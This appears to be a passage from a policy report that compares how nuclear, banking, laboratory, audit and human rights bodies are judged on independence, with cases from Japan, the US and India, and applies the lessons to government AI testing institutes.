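The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group opposed to nuclear power, is less sure of the NRA's independence. On the second day of the mission, it published *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), which examines employees whom private companies lend to the NRA. Some came from companies that the NRA regulates, or from their subcontractors, and worked in its licensing departments and regional offices. Government rules bar them from handling their own employer's business.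 CNIC accepts that they are not a particularly large share of the NRA's 1,064 staff, but points out that their number has grown significantly since 2012.

The complaint doesn't show that anyone has skewed a decision, and a regulator without industry experience would have its own problems. But it clearly falls under Requirement 17, which covers recruits from regulated companies. The ban on moving to ministries that promote nuclear power would not apply to these employees, who come from companies and presumably return to them.

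### What went wrong in 2007

The standard's wording was probably not the main fault. In 2007 the team used an older text, GS-R-1, which already required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology, so that it could judge and enforce without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. On a strict reading, an agency attached to the country's energy planners would have struggled to meet this requirement.

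Still, "effectively" is an ambiguous word to use in a standard. It can mean "in practice", which makes the test harder than a purely legal one, or "more or less", which makes it easier. The 2007 team supported its conclusion with the minister's legal duty and gave no example of NISA prevailing over the energy agency, which seems closer to the second meaning. GSR Part 1 has since added the passages on political and economic pressure, but a government could still argue that a regulator inside a promoting ministry meets the standard.

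The evidence was a bigger weakness. The main mission lasted six days, much of it at NISA's headquarters, and the reviewers relied heavily on documents and presentations from NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The mission's planners had wanted reviewers to have "sufficient contact with reality" and had proposed meeting local governments and campaign groups. The introduction to the IAEA report lists visits to a power station, the energy agency, other safety bodies and industry representatives, but mentions no local government or campaign group. Nearly everyone on the list had a stake in the existing system.

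The parliamentary inquiry had legal powers to obtain documents, and it collected evidence from 1,167 people in more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews. No peer review will match that, and few governments would invite one that tried. But the 2007 team could have chosen two or three disputes between NISA and a power company and asked for the correspondence. If NISA had given way each time, the file might have raised doubts that the organisation chart did not. (The chart should have raised some too.)

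Japan also had not asked for a follow-up mission by the time of the accident. A return visit might have shown whether Japan had acted on the 2007 team's recommendations, but it would have done less to test NISA's independence. A follow-up team checks what the host has done about earlier findings, and the only finding on independence was a suggestion to describe NISA's independence more clearly in law. If Japan had passed such a law, the reviewers could have closed the item without asking whether NISA was independent.

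So the evidence mattered most, and the mild grading made the mistake harder to correct. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a tougher report might have changed nothing before 2011. The form of the exercise also made it hard for the reviewers to be tough. They were guests of the regulator and described their visit as mutual learning, and their own countries could expect similar visits. They also came from a small profession. Philippe Jamet, who gave the closing remarks in 2007 as an IAEA director, led the 2016 mission as a French regulatory commissioner. People who expect to keep working together may hesitate to tell one another that they have been captured, though this isn't evidence of bias.

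### The American regulator since 2025

After an accident, Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the promoters of nuclear power. In the United States, Congress separated the two roles in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. By law, the president could remove the five members of the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

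President Trump has since given the White House more influence over the commission. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant new rules to his staff for review. In May he ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The same order set out a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, who said his removal was without cause and contrary to law.

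The courts were already reconsidering that law. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two federal employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. In September it did the same for a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and agreed to consider in *Trump v. Slaughter* whether Congress may protect such officials from dismissal.

An IRRS team would not have to settle the constitutional question, because even a lawful dismissal can make the remaining commissioners worry about their jobs when they vote on a reactor the president wants. But Requirement 4 contains no rule on dismissals, so a reviewer would have to rely on the general ban on undue pressure and show that the pressure had affected decisions or could affect them.

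The 18-month limit is harder to assess. Governments may reasonably want a regulator to be quick, and the May order complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. A deadline threatens independence if staff reach it with a safety question unanswered and feel unable to refuse the licence. A reviewer could look for such cases in the licensing files.

The instruction to consider the benefits of nuclear power is harder to reconcile with the texts. Article 8 of the Convention, which binds the United States, requires an effective separation between regulating and promoting, and under GSR Part 1 a regulator may not have duties that conflict with safety. Defenders of the order can reply that Congress, with support from both parties, had told the commission in 2024 not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily, and that the commission still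 has to find a reactor safe before licensing it. As I read the texts, that defence would be stronger if the benefits affected only how fast the commission works and not how much risk it accepts.

No team can examine any of this unless the US government invites one, as it did for a mission in 2010 and a follow-up in 2014. Other countries can raise the matter at the Convention's review meetings, but those discussions are confidential.

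### What AI institutes could borrow

Much of the nuclear standard would need little rewriting for a body without licensing powers. Whether or not an AI institute can ban a model, a government can give it enough money and staff, keep it free of conflicting duties and let it offer unwelcome advice. The split between Requirements 4 and 17 is also useful because it separates ministers' duties to the institute from the institute's own.

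The centre that tests models in Washington would immediately have difficulty with the rule against conflicting duties, because it is also industry's main contact in government. In London, a reviewer would look at the institute's host department, which has its own plans for the AI industry. Given the Japanese case, the reviewer should not rely on a minister's assurance that safety will come first, or even on a minister's legal duty to put it first. The reviewer should ask for an example of the institute publishing or advising something that the department disliked.

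Another GS-R-1 provision worth borrowing required a regulator to have the authority to communicate its decisions and opinions, and the basis for them, independently to the public. A body could meet this requirement without the power to license anything. The reported pause in the American centre's public reports would count against the centre under such a criterion.

Staff who come from developers raise the same problem as the NRA's borrowed employees. An institute could publish how many such staff it has, which companies they came from and whether they work on those companies' models. It could also record whether they expect to return to those companies.

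Other parts of the nuclear system rely on the regulator's power to give orders. GS-R-1 gave regulators the authority to demand any necessary information, even proprietary information, and to enter a site at any time. Under Requirement 17, they must act on serious risks regardless of the cost to the company. A reviewer assessing an AI testing institute that depends on voluntary access would have to replace these passages, perhaps with a criterion on what the institute does and tells the public when a developer refuses or restricts access.

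Reviewers would also have less evidence of how an AI institute behaves. A nuclear regulator's records include refused licences and ordered repairs, which reviewers can use to check whether it was willing to upset a powerful company. An AI institute's records are mostly test reports, drafts and access agreements, many of them confidential.

IRRS teams can observe an inspection because the inspector has a legal right to be in the plant and the host has agreed to bring visitors. Foreign reviewers who wanted to watch the institute test an unreleased model would probably need the developer's consent. By refusing, the developer could keep them from seeing the best evidence of whether the institute is independent of it. Governments could reduce this risk by giving peer reviewers a right to observe tests in their access agreements with developers before any review begins.

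## How bank reviewers grade independence

Reviewers of bank supervisors must choose one of four grades for each principle in their standard, including the one on independence, and explain the choice. Nuclear review teams write recommendations and suggestions but never grade a regulator. Because dozens of countries now have grades for bank supervision, economists can check whether countries with better grades have safer banks.

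### The Core Principles and who uses them

The Basel Committee first issued its Core Principles in 1997 and revised them in 2006, 2012 and 2024. Of the 29 current principles, 13 cover the powers and organisation of supervisors and 16 cover the rules they should set for banks. *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) calls the principles the "de facto minimum standard" for the field. Supervisors and central bankers from more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed the latest text, though no treaty obliges countries to follow it.

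Supervisors can use the principles to assess themselves, and regional groups can use them to review one another. The best-known assessments come from the Financial Sector Assessment Program, a broad examination of a country's financial system run jointly by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The programme is compulsory every five years for 32 jurisdictions with important financial sectors and every ten years for another 15, according to *India* (2025), a press release from the Reserve Bank of India. But the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* notes that grading against the Core Principles remains voluntary for every jurisdiction, so a government that expects a poor grade for independence can avoid getting one.

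### The nine criteria

Principle 2 covers the supervisor's independence, accountability, resources and legal protection. It has nine "essential criteria", which are minimum requirements for every country. The table summarises them from the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) and notes where the wording differs from the 2012 edition.

| Subject | What the criterion requires | Change in 2024 |
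|---|---|---|
| Interference | The law sets out the supervisor's independence. Neither government nor industry compromises it, and the supervisor has full discretion in its decisions on banks. | The discretion also covers setting policy on the safety of banks. |
| The head | Appointment and removal are transparent. The head serves a minimum term and can lose the job early only for reasons given in law, incapacity or misconduct. The reason is public. | None of substance |
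| Accountability | The supervisor publishes its objectives and accounts for its work towards them. | It must also publish its priorities regularly. |
| Governance | Officials at a suitable level can make decisions in good time. The structure of the governing body avoids real or apparent conflicts of interest. | The supervisor must define who may decide what, and have internal checks and balances. |
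| Conduct | Staff have professional credibility and integrity. There are rules on conflicts of interest and on using information from work, with penalties for breaking them. | None of substance |
| Money and staff | The supervisor can pay for enough good staff, outside experts, training, technology and travel. Its source of funds doesn't undermine its independence. | None of substance |
| Skills | The supervisor regularly compares the skills it has with those it will need, and fills the gaps. | It must also consider emerging risks. |
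| Priorities | The supervisor plans its work around the riskiest and most important banks. | None of substance |
| Legal protection | The law protects the supervisor and its staff from lawsuits, and from the cost of defending them, if they acted in good faith. | A footnote makes clear that this includes outside contractors and people who have since left. |

The criterion on the agency's head is the most precise. The nuclear standard has no rule on dismissals, but a bank reviewer can check whether the law allows dismissal without cause and whether the government has published its reasons for any dismissal. The minimum term matters too, because a head whom ministers can appoint for six months at a time has to keep pleasing them to stay in the job.

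The criteria include legal protection for officials because banks can sue them. An official who closes a bank may face a claim from its owners for far more than the official will ever earn, and even a hopeless claim costs money to fight. Without protection, officials might avoid decisions that a rich bank would contest.

The funding criterion doesn't prescribe a source, so reviewers have to judge whether a supervisor's arrangement gives anyone leverage over it. The money could come from fees on banks, a central bank's earnings or an annual vote in parliament. Fees make the supervisor less dependent on ministers but give the industry a reason to complain about its costs. An annual vote makes it more dependent on ministers.

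Principle 2 is weaker on capture by industry. The criterion on interference covers industry as well as government, and the rules on conduct should catch an official who owns shares in a bank. But the criteria set no minimum wait before officials can take a job with a bank they supervised. They also do not prevent a government from appointing a political ally as head of the supervisor, provided it does so transparently and for a proper term.

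The 2024 changes were mostly about openness and internal organisation. The Committee left the provisions on dismissal and funding almost exactly as they were.

### How assessors choose a grade

Assessors write a description of what they found under each criterion, then give one grade for the whole principle. The Committee's rules are roughly as follows:

- *Compliant*: the country meets every essential criterion that applies to it, without significant deficiencies. It can also earn this grade by showing that it achieves the principle in another way.
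- *Largely compliant*: there are only minor shortcomings, and they raise no concern about the authority's ability and clear intent to fix them within a set period.
- *Materially non-compliant*: there are severe shortcomings, even if formal rules exist. There is also evidence that supervision has clearly been ineffective or that practice is weak, or else the shortcomings are bad enough to cast doubt on the authority's ability to comply.
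- *Non-compliant*: the country has not put the principle into effect in any substantive way, or fails several essential criteria, or has manifestly ineffective supervision.

The Committee admits that the two middle grades are far apart and that assessors may struggle to choose between them. It left the gap "to force the assessors to make a clear statement". If there were a grade in between, many assessors would presumably use it whenever a host government objected.

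Some criteria matter more than others, so the grade doesn't depend on how many a country meets. The Committee wants at least two qualified outsiders with different perspectives to weigh the criteria. The host country must give these assessors access to laws, internal guidelines and, where possible, files on individual banks. The assessors should also meet ministries, bankers and auditors, and record any refusal to share information if it might make their assessment less accurate. They must check that people follow the law, because a good law is not enough for a good grade.

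The Basel Committee also warns against comparing countries by counting their grades. A country with many large international banks has to do more to earn "compliant" than one with a few small lenders, and some countries volunteer to be graded against extra criteria. The Committee advises readers to pay more attention to the commentary than to the grade.

### India's grade for independence

In March 2017, one assessor from the IMF and two outside experts assessed India's banking supervision at the authorities' request. The supervisor, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), is also the central bank. It had already assessed itself, and it gave the team access to its supervisory files. The team also met finance ministry officials and people from the industry. The IMF's *Detailed Assessment of Observance of the Basel Core Principles* (2018) reports the findings, which are based on the 2012 criteria.

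India is a hard case because the government owned banks that held 72 per cent of the industry's assets, so a strict supervisor would cause trouble mainly for the government's own banks.

The assessors found little wrong on seven of the nine criteria. The RBI funded itself from its central banking income and didn't need government money. Its supervision department had about 435 staff, and only about 1 per cent of the RBI's professional staff left each year. The RBI published annual reports and testified before parliament, and the law protected officials who acted in good faith.

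The problems came under interference and the appointment of the head:

- The RBI could remove the managers of a private bank or revoke its licence. With a state-owned bank, it could only advise the government to act.
- A private bank that lost its licence could appeal to the government, which had the final word.
- The government could give the RBI directions in the public interest after consulting its governor, and could supersede the RBI if it thought the bank was failing in its duties.
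- The governor had a maximum term of five years and no minimum. The government could dismiss the governor at will, without publishing a reason.
- The RBI had to name a member of each state-owned bank's board, so it had a part in running banks that it was supposed to supervise.

The team graded India "materially non-compliant" on Principle 2. This was severe, since the team also found that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had operational independence in most respects. The government had never used its powers to direct the RBI, supersede it or dismiss a governor, but the team decided that the existence of such broad powers undermined the RBI's legal independence.

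The government could have cited its decades of restraint as evidence, though ambiguous, that the RBI was independent in practice, which is what the grades are supposed to measure. Ministers never dismissed a governor, but that may be because they respected the RBI or because governors took care not to provoke them, and a visiting team can't easily tell which.

The unused powers soon looked less harmless. In autumn 2018, during a dispute over bank rules and the RBI's reserves, Indian newspapers reported that the finance ministry had begun consulting the governor under the section of the law that lets the government give the RBI directions. The government never issued any. The governor, Urjit Patel, resigned that December, citing personal reasons.

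The grades also show how much depends on judgement. The assessors counted the RBI's lack of power over state-owned banks against India under both Principle 1, on supervisors' powers, and Principle 2. They graded India "largely compliant" on Principle 1, so the same weakness contributed to one grade above the gap the Committee deliberately left and one below it.

The assessors wanted India to amend the Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 to give the governor a minimum term. The government could end the term early only if due process established incapacity, dereliction of duty or unethical behaviour, and it would have to publish its reasons. They also wanted parliament to give the RBI the same authority over state-owned banks as over private ones, and preferably to remove the government's power to supersede the RBI's decisions. If new legislation proved too difficult, the government could sign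 an agreement to defer to the RBI on supervision, as it had recently done on monetary policy. This would be quicker but weaker, because a later government could abandon the agreement without going to parliament.

India's official response didn't address the grade on independence. The authorities thanked the team, pointed out that the 2012 criteria were harder than those used for India's previous assessment, and promised to consider the recommendations. They also disputed criticisms of compulsory lending to priority sectors, the treatment of state government bonds, and rules on reporting money laundering.

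The IMF's next assessment, published in February 2025, again recommended stronger independence and powers for regulators, particularly over state-owned institutions, according to Bizz Buzz's *India's financial system resilient but reforms needed*. That November the RBI published a long summary of the World Bank's companion report. The summary didn't mention the RBI's own independence, but it affirmed India's commitment to international standards "in a suitable manner, attuned to domestic needs". A published grade had made the weakness easy to find, but seven years later the assessors were still recommending much the same changes.

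### Whether better grades mean safer banks

If the grades measure something useful, banks in countries with good grades should be safer. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, tested this on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's safety by its Z-score, which shows how far profits would have to fall before losses used up the bank's capital:

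Z = (average return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank with an average return of 1 per cent, capital of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent has a Z-score of 6. Its return would have to drop six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank.

In 2011, Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between a country's overall compliance and its banks' Z-scores. They also found none when they looked at individual components of compliance, or at a Z-score for a country's whole banking system. Economists who later analysed the grades reported a strong association between the soundness of banks and the institutional setting for supervision, which includes independence. The evidence from grades is mixed, but the 2011 result still needs explaining.

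One explanation is that the grades are poor measurements. Assessors differ in strictness, and the standard sets higher requirements for some countries than for others. Turning the grades into an index distorts them further, since evenly spaced numbers would hide the wide gap in the middle of the scale. Random errors of this kind make a real relationship look weaker than it is. The study also used grades from before 2012, when a single principle covered independence along with supervisors' objectives and powers, so it could not isolate the effect of independence.

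Another possibility is that the grades describe laws accurately but governments get around those laws. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to study how governments chose central bank governors. They found that political appointments became more common after the 1980s, particularly following reforms meant to protect governors from political interference. These appointments were also associated with less independence in practice and worse economic and financial results. A government that can no longer dismiss a governor has more reason to appoint an ally. Principle 2 would do little to stop this, because its criterion on the head covers the appointment process but not the appointee's political ties.

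The link between supervision and soundness may also be weak in itself. A recession or property crash can ruin banks even under an excellent supervisor, and the Committee says that supervision cannot guarantee that banks won't fail. Timing can also hide a link, because if governments strengthen supervision after a crisis, countries will get good grades while their banks are still in trouble.

Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, ran a fairer test by using a better measure of independence and following countries over time. They built their index from specific rules rather than the assessors' grades. These rules included who appoints and removes the agency's head, how long the head serves and whether the agency can issue regulations without government approval. They looked at what happened to more than 3,000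 banks in 43 countries when those rules changed between 1999 and 2019.

After reforms that increased supervisors' independence, banks had fewer non-performing loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying properly). A plausible reason is that supervisors protected from ministers can be stricter. Governments gain votes from easy credit, and state-owned banks tend to lend more in election years. Banks also lent less after the reforms, which could be a drawback if some of the lost loans were good ones. There was no sign that profits or efficiency fell.

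The study used data on individual banks partly to deal with the timing problem, since one bank's bad loans are unlikely to make a government rewrite its laws. It can't rule out that governments improved other things at the same time. Two of its three authors work at the Bank of England, which has an obvious interest in the value of independent supervision, but that is no reason to think their numbers are wrong.

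*Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports results from a larger index covering 98 countries. A one-unit rise in independence was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in a bank's share of non-performing loans. The benefit was larger where the central bank was the supervisor. It also appeared during banking crises, but those results were less robust, and crises are too rare for the researchers to tell whether independence prevents them. The relationship disappeared when they replaced their index with a common measure of central bank independence. A general measure of a public body's independence may therefore miss what matters for a particular job.

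These results make it less likely that independence has no effect on soundness. The different outcome measures can't fully explain the disagreement with the 2011 study, because the 2020 paper also found that returns on assets were less volatile after reforms, and that volatility is the denominator of the Z-score. The disagreement more likely comes from the grades themselves and from comparing countries at one moment instead of following them through reforms. The results suggest that certain legal protections help, but they don't validate the grades. They also suggest that a four-point grade for a whole principle is a crude way to detect those protections.

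The grades may also be crude because so many countries do badly. Sowerbutts cites an IMF count in which 80 per cent of countries have inadequate independence, the worst record for any of the Core Principles. A grade that most countries fail does little to distinguish the bad from the very bad. It can still put pressure on governments, but that pressure hasn't been enough to fix the problem. After the banking turmoil of 2023, *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) still listed lack of independence and resources among the obstacles to effective supervision.

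### Grades and ungraded findings

Nuclear reviewers in Japan in 2007 and bank assessors in India in 2017 judged similar evidence in opposite ways. The team in Japan was reassured by a minister's legal duty, though it had no example of the minister honouring it. The team in India objected to a law that allowed ministers to overrule or dismiss the supervisor, though it had no example of their doing so. The bank assessors were more cautious, partly because their criteria were more specific. They could check whether a governor had a minimum term, whereas the nuclear reviewers had to decide whether a regulator was "effectively independent", which leaves more room for a charitable reading.

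A compulsory grade might also have helped in Japan. The bank scale would have required the nuclear team to state whether the shortcoming was minor or severe, so it could not have stopped at a mild suggestion. The team might have chosen "largely compliant" and been just as wrong, but the report would have contained a definite judgement that critics could dispute.

The choice of reviewers matters too. Nuclear review teams consist largely of serving regulators whose own agencies can expect to be reviewed. The team that assessed India had an IMF official and two outside experts, who had less reason to worry about being reviewed in turn. But the IMF has to keep working with the governments it assesses, so its staff still face some diplomatic pressure.

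Grades also have drawbacks, however. Journalists and ministers may remember "materially non-compliant" and skip the four pages of findings before it. A government may put its effort into disputing the grade, or decline the assessment altogether. A nuclear regulator that expects recommendations but no grade has less to lose by inviting reviewers, and may be franker with them.

The most useful feature of the bank method may be that assessors must write something under every criterion, even those where they find no fault, so readers can see what they checked and how strong the evidence was. Reviewers of an AI institute could do the same even if governments never agreed to let them give a grade.

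## Standards for bodies that test or audit without regulating

Most laboratories, inspectors and public auditors can only report what they find, whereas bank supervisors can close a bank and nuclear regulators can refuse a licence. A laboratory can record that a child's car seat broke in a crash test, but someone else has to ban the seat. International standards still cover laboratories, inspectors and public auditors, so a lack of legal power doesn't explain why AI institutes have no standard of their own. The standards for laboratories mostly protect the fairness of each test, while those for auditors protect the standing of the institution.

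### Testing laboratories

The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition is ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). It applies to any organisation that carries out tests, including a government laboratory.

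The standard defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", meaning that the laboratory has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they don't harm its work. A note lists near-synonyms such as neutrality, fairness and freedom from bias. The list comes from a standard for certification bodies, with the word "independence" deleted.

The requirements on impartiality are short:

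- The laboratory must organise and manage its work so as to safeguard impartiality, and its managers must be committed to this.
- It may not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality.
- It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those that come from its staff's relationships. Ownership, finances, contracts and shared resources can all be sources of risk.
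- When it finds a risk, it must be able to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises it.

A risky relationship is therefore not a breach in itself. A laboratory owned by a manufacturer can test that manufacturer's products, as long as it can show how it stops its owner from influencing the results.

Confidentiality rules matter just as much for an AI institute. A laboratory must tell the customer in advance what it intends to make public. It must keep everything else it learns confidential unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. This suits a company still developing a product, but it makes secrecy the default.

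### Inspection bodies

Inspectors rely more on professional judgement than laboratories do. Their standard, ISO/IEC 17020, treats independence separately from impartiality and used to divide inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies were independent of everyone with an interest in the items they inspected. Type B bodies were separate units that inspected only for their parent organisation, such as an oil company's own pipeline inspectors. Type C bodies also had ties to the items they inspected but could work for outside customers.

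The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, published in March 2026, has only two types of inspection body, "Type A" and "Type non-A", which ISO (2026) describes as less ambiguous. Both types must be impartial, but only Type A must be independent. Inspection bodies have three years to switch to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a page from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from an Australian accreditation body, sets out the conditions for Type A. The inspectors may not design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect or competing items, and they may not belong to a legal entity that does. A separate company may do so only if it cannot influence the result, whether through shared owners or board members, a common boss, or a contract that gives it control over the inspectors. The conditions for a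 non-A body are looser. Its parent must keep inspection adequately separate from its other activities, and the same person generally may not both make an item and inspect it.

Read literally, the Type A conditions could exclude many AI institutes for a reason that has little to do with developers. Government departments buy and use commercial AI models, so an institute inside a department may be part of a legal entity that uses the items it inspects. The concern is reasonable, because a department that has built its casework system around a model would not want that model to be found unsafe.

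The condition on contracts is more relevant to developers. An institute could hardly qualify as Type A if an access agreement let a developer rewrite its conclusions. It is less clear how an accreditation body would judge an agreement that gave the developer no say over the report but let it withhold its next model. The condition covers "any means" of influencing the outcome, which could include withholding a model, but ordinary clients can also take their business elsewhere.

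Another provision that would be useful to any AI institute requires inspectors to confirm that an item is ready for inspection. If the item doesn't match its description, they must record this and contact the client before going on. An institute could do the same when a developer submits a model that may differ from the version it plans to release.

### How accreditation works

Any laboratory can say that it follows ISO/IEC 17025. To prove it, the laboratory usually applies to an accreditation body, and most countries have one. The body's assessors read the laboratory's procedures, interview staff and watch them work. If the assessors are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for particular kinds of test.

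Assessors find impartiality harder to check than the calibration of a thermometer. In 2022 a committee of Italy's accreditation body issued recommendations to harmonise how assessors verify the requirements, including the clauses on impartiality (ACCREDIA (2022)). European Accreditation, the regional group for Europe, has considered whether assessors may declare a particular relationship unacceptable. It concluded that they should check only compliance with the clause, and not judge the method a laboratory uses to assess its risks. The introduction to the 2017 standard also makes the laboratory responsible for deciding which risks to address. A laboratory that judges its own relationships leniently could therefore probably keep its accreditation for some time.

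Accreditation bodies have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, and foreign peers check that they meet it. SECO's *The accreditation network*, from the Swiss economics ministry, describes a system in which national bodies belong to regional groups, which belong to a worldwide organisation. Since 1 January 2026 the worldwide organisation has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), formed by merging the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. It began with 126 accreditation bodies as full members and six recognised regional groups, according to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*. The regional groups evaluate their members, and evaluators from Global ACI check the groups. The main purpose is to make trade easier, because a country that trusts foreign accreditation doesn't have to repeat foreign tests.

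The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), one of the regional groups, updated its evaluation procedures in February 2026 (APAC, 2026). APAC appoints a team leader from its list of evaluators, and the body under evaluation can object to the choice if it gives reasons. The team studies documents, interviews staff and watches the body's assessors assess a laboratory. The body pays for the team's travel, and the evaluators' employers donate their time. The team records a "nonconformity" where the body has failed to meet a requirement and a "comment" where it could improve. A separate panel reviews the report, and a council then decides whether to recognise the body. The process must be repeated at least every four years.

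These procedures address two weaknesses of nuclear peer review. The first is that nuclear reviewers can expect the organisations they review to review them in turn. APAC should avoid picking a team leader whose own organisation was recently evaluated by someone from the host. The second is that nuclear reviewers cannot suspend or withdraw recognition, as APAC's council can. A suspended body has to tell its laboratories and may have to stop issuing accreditation documents that carry the international mark. However, APAC's evaluation reports are confidential by default, so outsiders can see which bodies have recognition but usually not what the evaluators thought of them.

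An AI institute could seek accreditation for its more settled tests. It could also copy proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and compare results. For example, the institutes in the international network could all test one open-weight model, and a large difference between their results would reveal a problem with at least one institute's method. But APAC's evaluations focus on competence. Assessors visiting an institute would check whether it can run and document a fair test, and would have little reason to ask whether a minister could stop it from publishing the result.

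### National audit offices

A national audit office examines how the government spends public money. It criticises the state that funds it, so its experience is useful for judging an AI institute's independence from ministers.

The offices' international organisation, INTOSAI, adopted its Lima Declaration in 1977 and the more specific Mexico Declaration in 2007. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration Mexico Declaration* reprints both. The auditors who met in Lima accepted that no state institution can be absolutely independent, since it is part of the state, but they insisted on independence from the organisations they audit. The eight principles in INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) build on this. ("SAI" stands for "supreme audit institution".) Together the declarations contain these demands:

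- *Legal status.* The constitution should establish the audit office and the necessary degree of independence, and a supreme court should protect it from interference.
- *Tenure.* The people who run the office need security of tenure, and legal immunity when they carry out their normal duties. The constitution should set the procedure for removing them.
- *Access.* Auditors can see all records on financial management and demand any other information they consider necessary, by a deadline.
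- *Publication.* The office has both a right and a duty to report. It decides what its reports contain and when to publish them.
- *Money.* If necessary, the office can apply for funds directly to whoever decides the national budget, which usually means parliament. It can then spend the money as it sees fit.

The other principles give the office a broad mandate, full discretion over its work and a way to follow up its recommendations. It chooses its own audits, although some public bodies may have the right to request specific ones.

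Some audit offices are courts and can issue binding judgments, but most can't. The Lima Declaration therefore requires an audited organisation to respond to findings within a set time and explain what it will do. If an office without judicial powers is dissatisfied with the response, it can go to the authority that is able to act.

The declaration also has two rules that would suit AI institutes. A government remains responsible for its decisions and can't excuse them by citing an auditor's findings, unless those findings are binding judgments. An institute could likewise state that a developer remains responsible for releasing a model that government testers have examined. The second rule lets auditors give expert advice, as long as it doesn't prejudge their later findings. An institute that helps a developer repair a model's safeguards and then tests them has a similar problem, because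 its staff may be reluctant to find that their own advice failed.

Countries have no treaty obligation to follow the declarations, though the UN General Assembly has recognised the Lima principles in two resolutions, according to IDI's *INTOSAI publications related to SAI Independence*. INTOSAI concedes in the Mexico Declaration's preamble that no audit office meets all of the detailed provisions. A reviewer can still use them to measure how far an office falls short, but a government with a poor result can reply that every other office falls short too.

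### Human rights institutions

The UN General Assembly adopted the Paris Principles in 1993 for national human rights commissions and similar bodies, most of which investigate and advise but can't give orders. GANHRI, an alliance of these institutions, grades its members A for full compliance with the principles and B for partial compliance. An institution with an A can speak in its own right at the UN Human Rights Council.

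As in accreditation, the judges are foreign peers. When Nepal's commission came up for review in March 2025, representatives from New Zealand, South Africa, Honduras and Serbia questioned its officials in Geneva, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal human rights body set to retain its A global ranking* (2025). The representatives recommended that the commission keep its A ranking, subject to a decision by GANHRI's bureau.

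That month, the same sub-committee recommended lowering India's human rights commission from A to B. It objected to the use of police officers in investigations, the government's power to appoint a senior civil servant as the commission's secretary general, and the lack of transparency in choosing members, according to The Wire's *India's National Human Rights Commission Faces Historic Downgrade*. GANHRI gave the commission a year to improve. The commission appealed, but the bureau rejected the appeal and sent the matter back to the sub-committee, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms at the Indian Human Rights* (2026).

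The Indian findings were mainly about appointments and staffing, but an institution can also lose its A status because of its conduct. Hungary's ombudsman was downgraded in 2022 for not speaking out effectively on several sensitive subjects, including the rights of minorities. A reviewer of an AI institute could look for similar silence, for example if the institute stopped publishing critical reports even though its legal position had not changed.

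### Funding, access and publication compared

| Standard | Funding | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 (laboratories) | Anyone may pay, including the product's maker. The laboratory must manage the risk. | No right of access. The customer normally supplies the item. | Confidential by default. The laboratory tells the customer beforehand what it will publish. |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A (inspection bodies) | The client may pay, but not in a way that gives the maker influence over the result. | No right of access. The client requests the inspection. | Much the same as for laboratories |
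| INTOSAI declarations (audit offices) | Enough money, with a direct request to the budget authority if necessary | A legal right to all relevant records | The office decides on content and timing. |
| Paris Principles (human rights institutions) | Adequate money, without financial control that might affect independence | The institution may hear anyone and obtain any document it needs. | The institution may address the public directly. |

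An example shows the difference on funding. Suppose a manufacturer pays a laboratory £5,000 to test a new bicycle helmet. The laboratory records the payment as a risk to its impartiality, fixes the fee before the test, pays its technicians the same salary whatever they find, and has a colleague who never deals with the manufacturer check the result. The helmet fails, and the annoyed manufacturer takes its next one elsewhere. The laboratory has done what ISO/IEC 17025 requires, even though the company whose product it judged paid for the test.

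Suppose a finance ministry sets the national audit office's budget each year at its own discretion, and the office audits the ministry. The auditors are careful, and nobody has ever found a mistake in their reports. The office would still fail INTOSAI's principle on financial autonomy, because the ministry could cut the office's budget after a critical report.

It makes sense to be stricter with the audit office because it has only one source of money, and the country has no second audit office to correct it if it becomes timid. The laboratory has other customers, and the manufacturer could have chosen a different laboratory.

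An AI institute resembles the audit office on this point, although it needs models from developers rather than money. Only a few companies build the most capable models. If one of them stops cooperating, the institute loses a large part of what it was set up to test and can't find another developer to replace it.

### Which standard fits an AI institute

ISO/IEC 17025 fits the daily work of testing. It would require an institute to write down its methods, keep records, check its staff for conflicts of interest and show what it has done about each one.

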